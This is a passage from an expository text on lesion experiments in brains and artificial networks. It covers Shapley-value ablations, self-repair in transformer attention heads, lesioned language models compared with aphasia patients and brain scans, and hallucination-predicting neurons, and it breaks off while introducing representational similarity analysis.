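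Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned every neuron and every connection singly, with 512 trials of 16 games for each. They could not test every combination, so they estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which came to about 70,000 combinations. The two methods ranked the parts differently. (Input neurons have negative numbers.)

| | Single lesions | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Most important neurons | −1 and −9, both inputs | 0, the output for "no action" |
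| Neurons that hinder play | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important connection | From neuron 0 to itself | From neuron 0 to itself |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Little effect | Strongly negative |

The single-lesion results are hard to reconcile with one another. Cutting the loop from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but lesioning neuron 0, which cuts that loop and ten other connections, did almost none. Changes in the correlations between neurons made the single-lesion results look more reliable than they were. The single lesions that most changed these correlations also tended to lower the score most, but the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values.

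The explanation turned out to be simple. Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. Neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it.

| Loop on neuron 0 | Input from −4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal play |
| Intact | Lesioned | Normal play |
| Lesioned | Intact | The player keeps freezing |
| Lesioned | Lesioned | Normal play |

A second lesion therefore repairs the damage done by the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in the 1960s. The table also explains the signs of the Shapley values. Suppose freezing lowers the score by 200 points. If the input is restored before the loop, the score falls by 200 when the input returns and rises by 200 when the loop returns. If the loop is restored first, neither changes the score. Averaged over the two orders, the loop gets +100 and the input −100. Together they contribute nothing, and Fakhar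 and Hilgetag remark that evolution could have removed the harmful input instead of adding a loop to cancel it.

They also attribute neuron 0's top rank to its loop, which is less convincing. Lesioning the neuron removes both the loop and the input, and the last row of the table shows that this is harmless. The neuron's high value must therefore come from combinations in which other neurons are lesioned too. When units are restored in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when a given unit returns, so its Shapley value reflects its contribution to badly damaged networks as much as to the intact one. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-lesion ranking biased, but I would say the two rankings measure different things. The single lesion is enough to show whether this network can do without neuron 0.

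### Pictures, experts and nine days of computing

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar, Kording and colleagues calculate a unit's Shapley value separately for each element of the network's output, instead of reducing the output to a single score. They call the unit's full set of values its Shapley mode. In a network that draws faces, each unit's mode is a picture showing how much the unit adds to each pixel.

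Dixit and colleagues applied this to a convolutional face generator with 1,987 units, called filters. Filters in the first layer contributed to large facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. The three in the last layer produced red, green and blue. They then grouped filters with similar modes and lesioned whole groups. The generator drew blond people when it lost the group for brown hair, and closed smiles instead of open ones when it lost the group for teeth. Losing the groups for both eyes and teeth left a dark patch around the eyes. Dixit and colleagues describe the closed smiles as an adaptation, but the generator's weights stayed the same. The closed smiles are what the remaining filters produce, just as the howl of Gregory's radio came from its remaining parts.

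The largest system they tested was the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each word or piece of a word to two of them. They lesioned combinations of the 256 experts, taken from 1,000 random orderings, and scored the model on arithmetic, recognising five languages and naming capital cities. This took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor, even with the weights rounded to four bits.

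Arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, while naming capitals relied on the first and last. One expert in an early layer mattered for every task. Average accuracy was 87.8% before lesioning, and removing this expert cut it by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. The team then tested the arithmetic ranking on school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, while removing the 40 highest-ranked lowered it to zero.

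So the ranking predicts which experts the model can lose. It may not have been worth nine days, though, because a single lesion was enough to identify the most important expert. The tests were also small, with 30 problems for each kind of arithmetic and 15 sentences for each language, so modest differences between experts may be noise.

In small digit classifiers, the same team compared Shapley values with the size of each neuron's weights, a common shortcut for judging importance. The two were almost uncorrelated in networks with up to about 50 hidden neurons, trained without a penalty on large weights. They agreed much better with a penalty. A researcher who has only the wiring can't tell which case applies.

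### Self-repair in language models

In a transformer, every part adds its output to a running total, and the model turns the final total into a score, or logit, for each possible next word. The amount that a part adds to the correct word's score is its *direct effect*. If an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer) has a direct effect of 0.5 and nothing else changes, lesioning it should lower the score by 0.5. Often the score falls by less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as

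$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" lesioned single heads in several models processing ordinary text, and found self-repair after lesions to many heads in the later layers. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the lesioned head's direct effect, so the damaged model did better than the intact one.

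Some of this involves no backup at all. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If the old size is *S* and the new one *S*′, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.51 and rescaling raises it by 0.30, so the score falls by 0.21 overall. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

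Self-repair can also occur because a lesion stops a later part from counteracting the lesioned one. If one part adds 1 to a score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, lesioning the first part removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. In the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John going to the shop, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that act like the later part.

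The same circuit contains a closer parallel to the pair of bed units. Three of its heads chiefly copy "Mary" to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) lesioned all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin between the scores of the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Lesioning the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual lesions added together.

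Gong and colleagues find backups without testing thousands of combinations. They lesion each head outside the three main ones twice, once with the main heads intact and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Bed unit *B* would rank high, because removing it has no effect while *A* works and a large one once *A* is gone. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the experimenter has to know which parts to remove first. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was 40%. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further cases, drawn from four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

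*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares the self-repair mechanisms in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads lesioned, self-repair totaled 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from increased contributions by parts other than the suppressing heads. The paper also reports self-repair after a model's weights were coarsely rounded, which weakens heads without silencing them.

### Silenced birds and damaged birds

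Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) reported the songbird result that Hu and colleagues compare with self-repair in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They studied Nif, a brain region that excites another region, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of a zebra finch's song. When they silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the songs resembled the babbling of young finches. When they destroyed Nif in five birds, the songs were back to normal by the time the birds resumed singing two days later.

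Recordings from HVC explained the difference. HVC's activity fell sharply as soon as Nif was gone, then recovered over the following hours and days, along with the song. A model in which HVC's cells gradually became easier to excite reproduced the recovery. Suddenly silencing Nif had therefore disrupted HVC's own function. Similarly, a drug in the motor cortex ruined rats' performance of a learned sequence of lever presses, but other rats could still perform the sequence after permanently losing that region.

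A lesion in a language model is also sudden, because later parts receive input unlike anything in training. But self-repair makes the damage smaller than the head's direct effect, whereas silencing Nif made its role look larger than it was. The model also can't recover any further, because its weights are fixed. Retraining is the nearest equivalent of waiting two days. Meyes and colleagues lesioned up to 80% of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and a single round of retraining still restored most of its accuracy. But the network needed more practice on its task, while Otchy and colleagues had chosen skills that recover without practice.

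### What to put in a unit's place

An experimenter who lesions an artificial unit has to replace its activity with something, usually zero, the unit's average, or its activity on another input. Rushing and Nanda compared these choices on one head, using the words for which it mattered most. Setting the activity to zero shrank the running total every time, using the average shrank it 98.75% of the time, and using activity from other text shrank it 90.66% of the time. Setting the activity of another head, in the last layer, to zero could raise the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word. Only the rescaling of the running total could have caused this, so the rise is not evidence of what the head does.

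Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three choices on one scale. They asked language models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that differed in a single detail. If a unit's activity is *a* for the statement and *a*′ for its partner, with midpoint *m*, then replacing the activity with *v* gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

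A unit's activity might be 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, with an average of 4 over all statements.

| Replacement | Value | Dose λ | Signal that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | "True" |
| Average | 4 | 0 | None |
| Activity from the false partner | 2 | −1 | "False" |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | "False", at twice the usual strength |

Setting this unit to zero reverses and exaggerates its signal instead of removing it. If the two activities were 4.5 and 3.5, for example, zero would give a dose of −8. Zeroing a unit therefore applies a different dose to every statement, and the experimenter hasn't chosen any of these doses.

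Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose deliberately to find out whether later parts switch on after a lesion. A spare part that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal is weak enough, then rise. A part that always opposes the signal in proportion should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

This γ is a slope, not a Shapley value. If a part's own contribution is 1 and its slope is −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The part follows the same rule in both cases, although the change looks like compensation. Across four models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well.

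In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the team could test also followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these two tasks. However, both tasks require only a single word, and the team chose the 81 components because their outputs were linked to words about truth and falsity. The straight lines also cast doubt on Gong and colleagues' description of backups as "dormant". Their eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the lesion, and the contribution grew as more of the main heads were removed. Both results fit a steady response to a changing input. Whether the backups switch on suddenly or respond steadily, the single lesion understates what the main heads do in the intact model.

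### What a share of credit leaves out

Shapley values can't distinguish two bed units that back each other up from two that are both indispensable. If the network needs both, whichever unit is restored second gets all the credit, so each unit's average is again ½.

| | Damage from each single lesion | Shapley value of each unit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | ½ | −1 |
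| Both units are necessary | 1 | ½ | +1 |

Single lesions do separate these cases. So does the interaction in the last column, which Fakhar and Hilgetag calculate by taking the joint value of two parts and subtracting the value each has when the other is lesioned. In their network, the loop on neuron 0 and the input from −4 had the strongest positive interaction. They then knew where to look, but they had to follow the neurons' activity during a game to learn that the loop keeps the player from freezing.

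Dixit and colleagues accept that the same limit applies to their experts. A high value for arithmetic doesn't show whether an expert adds digits, carries, or only keeps the numbers in a form that other experts can use, and more lesions of the same kind wouldn't show this either.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a more informative test. It starts from a proposed algorithm and swaps activity between inputs, as Gupta and colleagues did when training their networks. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think one part holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but give that part the activity it has for 4, 5 and 6. If we are right, the network should answer 12, which is 4 + 5 + 3. If we set the part to zero instead, we could learn only that the answer goes wrong.

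## Lesions in language models

Neuropsychologists study which mistakes occur together after brain damage, and which abilities can fail separately, to learn how the brain is organized. Around 1990, researchers began to apply the same reasoning to artificial networks that could read a few dozen words, and they now apply it to language models with billions of weights. A damaged model often makes mistakes that resemble a patient's, but the same mistake can have different causes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that a system's inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence about the mechanism that connects them. Lesions can provide better evidence, but how much better depends on the controls.

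### A reading network with dyslexia

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Plaut and Shallice (1993) explain in *Deep Dyslexia* that these patients also confuse words that look alike and read concrete words better than abstract ones. Nobody had a good explanation for why almost every known patient had all these symptoms.

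Hinton and Shallice (1991) found a possible explanation by damaging a network, which Guest and colleagues describe as one of the earliest uses of the technique. The network had learned to turn the spellings of 40 words into meanings, which *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) describes as patterns over 68 semantic features. Because the network had feedback connections, its activity kept changing until it settled into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Each word had its own attractor, and the network would settle into it from any starting pattern that was close enough.

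When the network is given the word "cat", it first produces a rough version of the meaning near the attractor for "cat", and feedback connections then move it to that attractor. A lesion shifts the borders between attractors, so the same rough version may now end up at "dog", because the meanings are similar. It may also end up at "cot", because similar spellings tend to produce similar rough versions. A single lesion can therefore cause both kinds of error, so we don't have to assume that every patient had two separate injuries.

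Plaut later cited the similarity between damaged networks and damaged brains as support for the view that human cognition follows similar principles. The similarity alone is weak support, since other mechanisms could produce the same visual and semantic errors. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* gives better evidence. It reports that healthy people also make both kinds of error when they try to recognise degraded words, and that the intact network does the same when its input is degraded. An explanation that relies on two injuries can't account for these errors in healthy people.

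### Opposite deficits without separate modules

A patient may be able to read concrete words like "table" but not abstract words like "truth" simply because abstract words are harder. Neuropsychologists have also found patients with the opposite problem, which rules out this explanation. They call the pair of cases a double dissociation, and many have inferred from such pairs that the brain has two separate modules, in this case one for concrete words and one for abstract words.

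In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced the same pair of deficits in a network without such modules. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the feedback connections and depended less on the forward connections, which lead from spelling to meaning. Lesioning the forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, while lesioning the feedback connections mainly impaired concrete words.

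For example, suppose concrete words get 40% of the support they need from the forward connections and 60% from feedback, while abstract words get 70% and 30%. Each lesion halves the support from one set of connections.

| Lesion | Support left for concrete words | Support left for abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Forward connections | 80% | 65% |
| Feedback connections | 70% | 85% |

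The deficits are opposite, even though concrete and abstract words both use both sets of connections. One set handles forward processing and the other handles feedback, but neither is specific to one kind of word. The chip can produce the same double dissociation if one lesion stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, even though one processor runs both games.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In Plaut's network, random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit, depending on which connections it hit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 random lesions impair concrete and abstract words equally on average, but the difference between the two scores is normally distributed with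 a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will impair concrete words by at least 20 points more than abstract words, and about 23 will do the reverse. If researchers publish only the most striking cases, they will report separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

An experimenter with a network can repeat each lesion many times and see whether damage in one place reliably causes one deficit, whereas neuropsychologists may have only one patient of each kind. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to infer cognitive structure, so neuropsychologists have to judge each pattern of deficits individually, together with other evidence.

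### Finding language units with a brain-imaging test

Researchers who lesion a large language model must first choose which of its many thousands of units to lesion. To choose them, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain. The person reads sentences and strings of made-up words in a scanner, and the areas that respond more strongly to sentences count as the language network.

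AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For every unit, they compared its average activity in the two conditions:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{sentences}} - \bar{a}_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{(s^2_{\text{sentences}} + s^2_{\text{non-words}})/240}}$$

Here *ā* is the unit's average activity and *s*² is its variance. The units with the highest *t* became the model's language units. Each unit is one number in the output of one layer, so Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, has 131,072 units.

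They then lesioned the top 0.125% to 1% of units in ten models and tested them on three sets of language tasks, mostly about grammar and meaning. As a control, they lesioned three random sets of the same number of units in each model, chosen from the remaining units. Lesioning 0.125% of the units, about 164 in Llama 3 8B, lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations for language units and 0.1 for random ones. With 1% of its language units lesioned, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool" and then repeated "fool". After a random lesion, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

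The random control shows that the damage doesn't come only from the number of units lost. But the language units are, by definition, more active for sentences, and the tests consist of sentences, so silencing these units probably disturbs the later layers more than silencing random ones, whatever their function. A fairer control would lesion other units whose loss changes the network's activity by the same amount.

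We also need to know which abilities the lesion spares. AlKhamissi and colleagues call the human network specific to language partly because people who lose it can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's thoughts. But a model has to write its answers to arithmetic problems, so one that can only write "fool" will fail them even if it can still do the arithmetic. The scores it gives to possible answers would be more informative than what it writes. If the lesion is specific to language, the correct answer should still get the highest score.

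The same approach worked less consistently for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units using the contrasts neuroscientists use to find brain networks for demanding tasks and for social reasoning. Removing these units specifically impaired reasoning in only three of the ten models and social inference in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) tests such units more strictly in 16 models, comparing them with both random units and the units least active during the task.

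### Mapping a model's errors onto the brain

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) gave a damaged language model two of the tests that clinicians give to people with aphasia, picture naming and sentence completion. Their database covers 410 patients, but only 214 had usable records for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.

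They used LLaVA, a model with 13 billion weights that can process pictures. Instead of silencing units, they multiplied each chosen weight *w* by a random factor:

$$w' = w(1 + \varepsilon)$$

The average of *ε* is zero, and its standard deviation sets how severe the damage is. The researchers created 7,200 versions of the model by varying the layer, the share of the layer affected and the severity. They classified each wrong answer as they would a patient's. For example, "goat" for a picture of a sheep is a semantic error, and "sheeb" is a phonemic one.

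They then estimated where a person who made these errors would have brain damage:

1. Using the patients' data, they fitted an equation for each of 24 brain regions that predicts the damage there from the proportions of different errors.
2. They put the damaged model's error proportions into these equations and got a predicted brain lesion.
3. They found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's and averaged their real lesions.
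4. They checked whether the predicted lesion was more similar to this average than to the average lesion of five random patients.

It was more similar for 67.1% of the 1,987 usable damaged versions in picture naming and 68.3% of the 2,228 in sentence completion, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The median gain in correlation was small, about 0.07 for picture naming and 0.08 for sentence completion.

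Fridriksson and colleagues write that their method doesn't guarantee this agreement, but it makes agreement very likely. The equations summarise what kind of lesion patients with certain errors have, and the five matched patients have similar errors and come from the same group. Both therefore estimate the lesion that goes with those errors, so they should tend to agree whatever produced the errors. An invented profile with 60% semantic errors and 40% missing answers would probably also match the five nearest patients better than five random ones. Comparison with random patients can't reveal this problem, but putting invented error profiles through the same steps would. The model's results would have to beat the results from those profiles.

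The same objection applies to a second result. When the model made mostly semantic errors, the equations predicted damage to the brain's ventral (lower) language pathway, and when it made more phonemic errors, they predicted damage to the dorsal (upper) pathway. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this division may come from the patients' data, in which the two kinds of error are already associated with damage to those pathways.

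Semantic errors peaked when the damage was in roughly layers 8 to 20 of 40. Phonemic errors were much rarer than in patients, probably because the model handles words and pieces of words instead of assembling sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues propose reversing the mapping by starting with patients' errors and finding which damage to the model best reproduces them. If patients with semantic problems consistently matched one set of layers and patients with phonemic problems matched another, the model's own organisation would be part of the evidence.

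*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports lesions that reproduce the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors, except for those who mostly substituted similar-sounding real words, such as "sheep" for "sheet", an error the model seldom made. A profile consists of only a few percentages, so a search through enough lesions is likely to find a close match for many patients. To test whether the match extends beyond these percentages, researchers could choose a lesion using half of a patient's answers, then use the lesioned model to predict which of the remaining pictures that patient will get wrong.

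### Scoring models and patients on the same symptoms

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) compared the full range of symptoms instead of looking for the best match. The researchers used five models with about a billion weights each. For each lesion, they chose one of seven weight matrices in one layer and set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its weights to zero. Setting the weights to their average instead gave similar results.

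The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 responses. A language model used as an automatic scorer checked them for symptoms such as unclear meaning, missing grammar or endless repetition. It scored 6,000 samples of speech from people with and without aphasia in the same way. Every symptom appeared in the damaged models, and some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others. But the overall frequency and mix of symptoms were very different from those in people. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia depends on how the human brain learns and processes language, and is not simply the result of damage to any language system.

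In the lesioned models, damage to early layers mostly caused problems with grammar and meaning, while damage somewhat past the middle caused more problems with fluency and word form. In all three model families, lesions to attention layers caused a different mix of symptoms from lesions to the other layers. These findings don't require assuming that the models resemble a brain. In a model with 7 billion weights, however, lesions to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

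Other researchers have looked for lesions that cause a known type of aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical, and in Wernicke's it is fluent but makes little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that lesioning components linked to one of these types caused more systematic, aphasia-like decline than random lesions of the same size. In *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), Broca-like speech followed widespread damage to a model's experts, while Wernicke-like speech followed more localised damage. Neurologists classically associate both disorders with damage to particular regions, so the model matched Broca's aphasia better in its symptoms than in its pattern of damage.

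*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found that many supposedly aphasic outputs were garbled text. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to distinguish several types of aphasia from healthy speech and from machine garbling, and used it to guide their lesions. They asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and ranked its attention heads by how aphasic the answer became when they silenced each one. They then silenced more and more heads until the classifier gave the target type of aphasia a probability of at least 50%, and restored any heads they hadn't needed to silence.

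Searching for lesions with the classifier worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target. Methods that searched by comparing the text with patients' speech instead succeeded in at most 10. The classifier was also used to judge whether the search had succeeded, which would be a serious problem if human experts hadn't agreed with its label for 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

The output does look like aphasia, but the researchers selected the lesions for that resemblance. Llama 2 7B has more than a thousand attention heads, and finding a combination that makes one answer sound like Broca's aphasia doesn't mean that those heads handle grammar. A person with Broca's aphasia has trouble both retelling Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich, so a lesion found with one task should cause the same symptoms on the other, but the lesions generalised poorly. Another method,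 steering, generalised better. The researchers recorded the model's average activity while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted its average for healthy speakers' transcripts, and added the difference to its activity while it was writing. But this may just make the model imitate the speech it has read, without any underlying impairment.

### Lesioned models and brain scans

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, compared models with healthy brains rather than with patients' errors. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native English, Chinese or French. For each small piece of brain tissue, they fitted an equation that predicts its response from a model's activity for the same text. They scored each equation by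 the correlation between predicted and actual responses in parts of the story not used for fitting.

They then lesioned six models and fitted the equations again. To choose the weights, they trained each model further on novels in each language and calculated the importance of every weight *θ* for language *L*:

$$I_L(\theta) = |\theta| \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta_t}\right|$$

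The fraction measures how sensitive the model's prediction error is to the weight at training step *t*. A weight scores high if it is large and the error is sensitive to it. Adding the three languages' scores identified a shared core, and comparing their rankings identified weights that mattered mainly for one language. Each lesion set the top 1% of weights to zero.

Lesioning the shared core reduced the correlation with brain responses by 60.32% on average. The models predicted brain activity much better after random lesions, which served as a control. But the core lesion damaged far more than what the brain and the model have in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A perplexity of 6.75 corresponds to choosing between 6.75 equally likely options. Guessing at random from the model's whole vocabulary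 would give a perplexity of only about 150,000.

We can't tell from this whether the lost weights did something brain-like or whether a ruined model is simply bad at predicting anything about language. Cui and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest lesioning other weights to make the model equally bad at language. If lesions to the core still reduced brain prediction more, the core would matter for a more specific reason. If the other models were as badly damaged as Qwen, the 40% of the original correlation that survived may not have depended on language ability at all. It could come from something as simple as when the words occurred.

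The lesions to single languages are better evidence because the models remained usable. Cui and colleagues show an example in which lesioning the weights for English, Chinese or French did the most damage to predictions for listeners of that language. The English and French lesions also damaged predictions for each other's listeners more than for Chinese listeners. Cui and colleagues conclude that both the models and the brain combine a shared system with smaller specialisations for each language.

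This is reasonable for the models, although Plaut's network shows that such a pattern doesn't require separate modules, and Cui and colleagues don't claim any. It is more doubtful for the brain, because only the models had lesions. A model with damaged English represents English text less well, so we would expect it to predict English listeners' brain responses less well even if their brains processed all languages in the same way. Scanning people fluent in two of the languages while they listen to each would help. If lesioning the French weights impairs predictions only while they listen to French, the effect comes from the text and not from having a French speaker's brain.

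### When single neurons are too small to measure

Cui and colleagues lesioned millions of weights at once, and AlKhamissi and colleagues at least dozens of units. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, investigated how precisely a function can be localized. The practical aim was pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing the parts it needs least.

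Mishra studied models that solve school mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. To measure the importance of a part of a model, Mishra removed it and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text of a correct solution. When Mishra measured only the prediction of the final answer, almost every part seemed unimportant, because the model only had to copy the answer from the reasoning. In two models with 1.5 billion weights, pruning attention heads by their effect on the final answer left accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower than pruning the same number by their effect on the reasoning.

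Removing a single neuron had almost no detectable effect, even when the reasoning was the measure. One of the models has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Removing one neuron changed the prediction error by a median of 0.000024. Changes no larger than the computer's rounding errors shifted it by about 0.0001, four times as much.

Mishra then ranked neurons, or groups of neurons, separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings.

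| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Only groups of about 100 neurons or more had a reproducible rank. This is compatible with the results of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose smallest lesion in Llama 3 8B silenced about 164 units, and doesn't rule out a function for larger parts. An attention head handles 128 numbers at once, and in a preliminary test, removing one head reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra draws no conclusion from this because removing one of three randomly chosen heads in a larger model also reduced accuracy by 45 points.

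Mishra attributes the failure for single neurons to cancellation. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group made predictions worse in 45 cases, but the effects of removing each neuron alone added up to an improvement in all 50. Interactions between neurons could cause this, much as backup parts can hide the effect of a single lesion. But a tiny, consistent measurement error would do the same, because it would add up over 100 measurements. Random noise alone would have produced an improvement in only about half of the sums. Since the individual effects are smaller than the rounding errors, these data can't distinguish the two explanations.

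The reasoning-specific parts were also hard to isolate. Mishra subtracted each neuron's importance for ordinary text from its importance for reasoning and removed the 1% of neurons with the largest difference. This raised the model's prediction error on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 when Mishra skipped the subtraction and removed the 1% most important for reasoning. The neurons this model needs for mathematics are largely ones it needs for everything, as with the adder in the 6502. Mishra tested neurons in only one model family and on one kind of problem, so the threshold of 100 may not hold elsewhere.

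### Hallucination neurons

A single neuron can be useful for prediction even if removing it has little effect. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a very small set of neurons shows when a language model is hallucinating, or stating something false as if it were true. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma and a medical version of it, each with 4 billion weights.

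They asked each question ten times and kept only those that the model always or never answered correctly. They then trained a simple classifier to use the activity of 348,160 neurons to tell the two groups apart. A penalty on each neuron used reduced the classifier's selection to between two and ten. Using Gemma's selected neurons, the classifier rated a hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a correct one 97% of the time on medical questions, 81% on general trivia and 63% on questions from web searches.

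Silencing the neurons had a small effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, only one percentage point lower than the 48.2% it scored after random neurons in the same layers were silenced. Cavus and colleagues consider the effect real because it was statistically significant, but they didn't test whether the model also got worse at other tasks.

They also tested whether other neurons could take the place of these. If two neurons, *A* and *B*, are active on almost the same questions, a classifier that is penalized for each neuron it uses will keep only one of them. It may choose *A* because *A* is slightly more informative about the particular questions used, and it would have chosen *B* if a few of those questions had been different. The experimenter would then report *A* as the hallucination neuron.

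The classifier seems to have chosen somewhat arbitrarily among similar neurons. Of the 22 neurons it chose for Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had left out. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on random resamples of the same questions, the overlap between the chosen sets averaged 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. A classifier with a different penalty, which allows weight to be spread across similar neurons, gave its highest weights to almost entirely different neurons. No neuron was chosen for all three sets of questions.

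Yet a classifier trained on trivia also worked on medical questions, scoring 87%. The information about hallucination is therefore fairly general, but it is spread over many neurons, and each search picks a few of them. Still, the trivia and medical searches shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, and one of these also turned up in the medical version of Gemma.

Random neurons are a weak control for a claim about location, because most of them carry little information about hallucination. Cavus and colleagues propose lesioning neurons that the classifier left out but that correlate closely with the selected ones. If silencing those does as much damage, the selected neurons are only a sample from a larger group, and the next lesion should target the whole group.

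## Representational similarity between brains and networks

When a system spreads information over many units, as Gemma seems to do with hallucination, there may be no single unit to look for in another system. Comparing a brain with an artificial network is harder still, because the two have different numbers of units and nobody knows which neuron should correspond to which artificial one. Brain scanners also measure small blocks of tissue, called voxels, instead of single neurons, and each voxel contains many cells.

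Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed RSA as a way to compare systems with different numbers of units. RSA records the differences between a system's activity patterns in a table with one row and one column for each stimulus, so brain scans, electrode recordings and artificial networks all give tables of the same size for the same stimuli. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, add that researchers can also build such a table from human behaviour, for example from how often people confuse two pictures. RSA's inventors intended it to compare different kinds of systems from the start, whereas researchers developed lesions, tuning curves and connectomes for brains and later applied them to machines.

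### Four pictures and six distances

Suppose we show four pictures to an animal and an image classifier. We record three neurons in the animal and two units in the classifier.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Dog | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Car | 1 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Lorry | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

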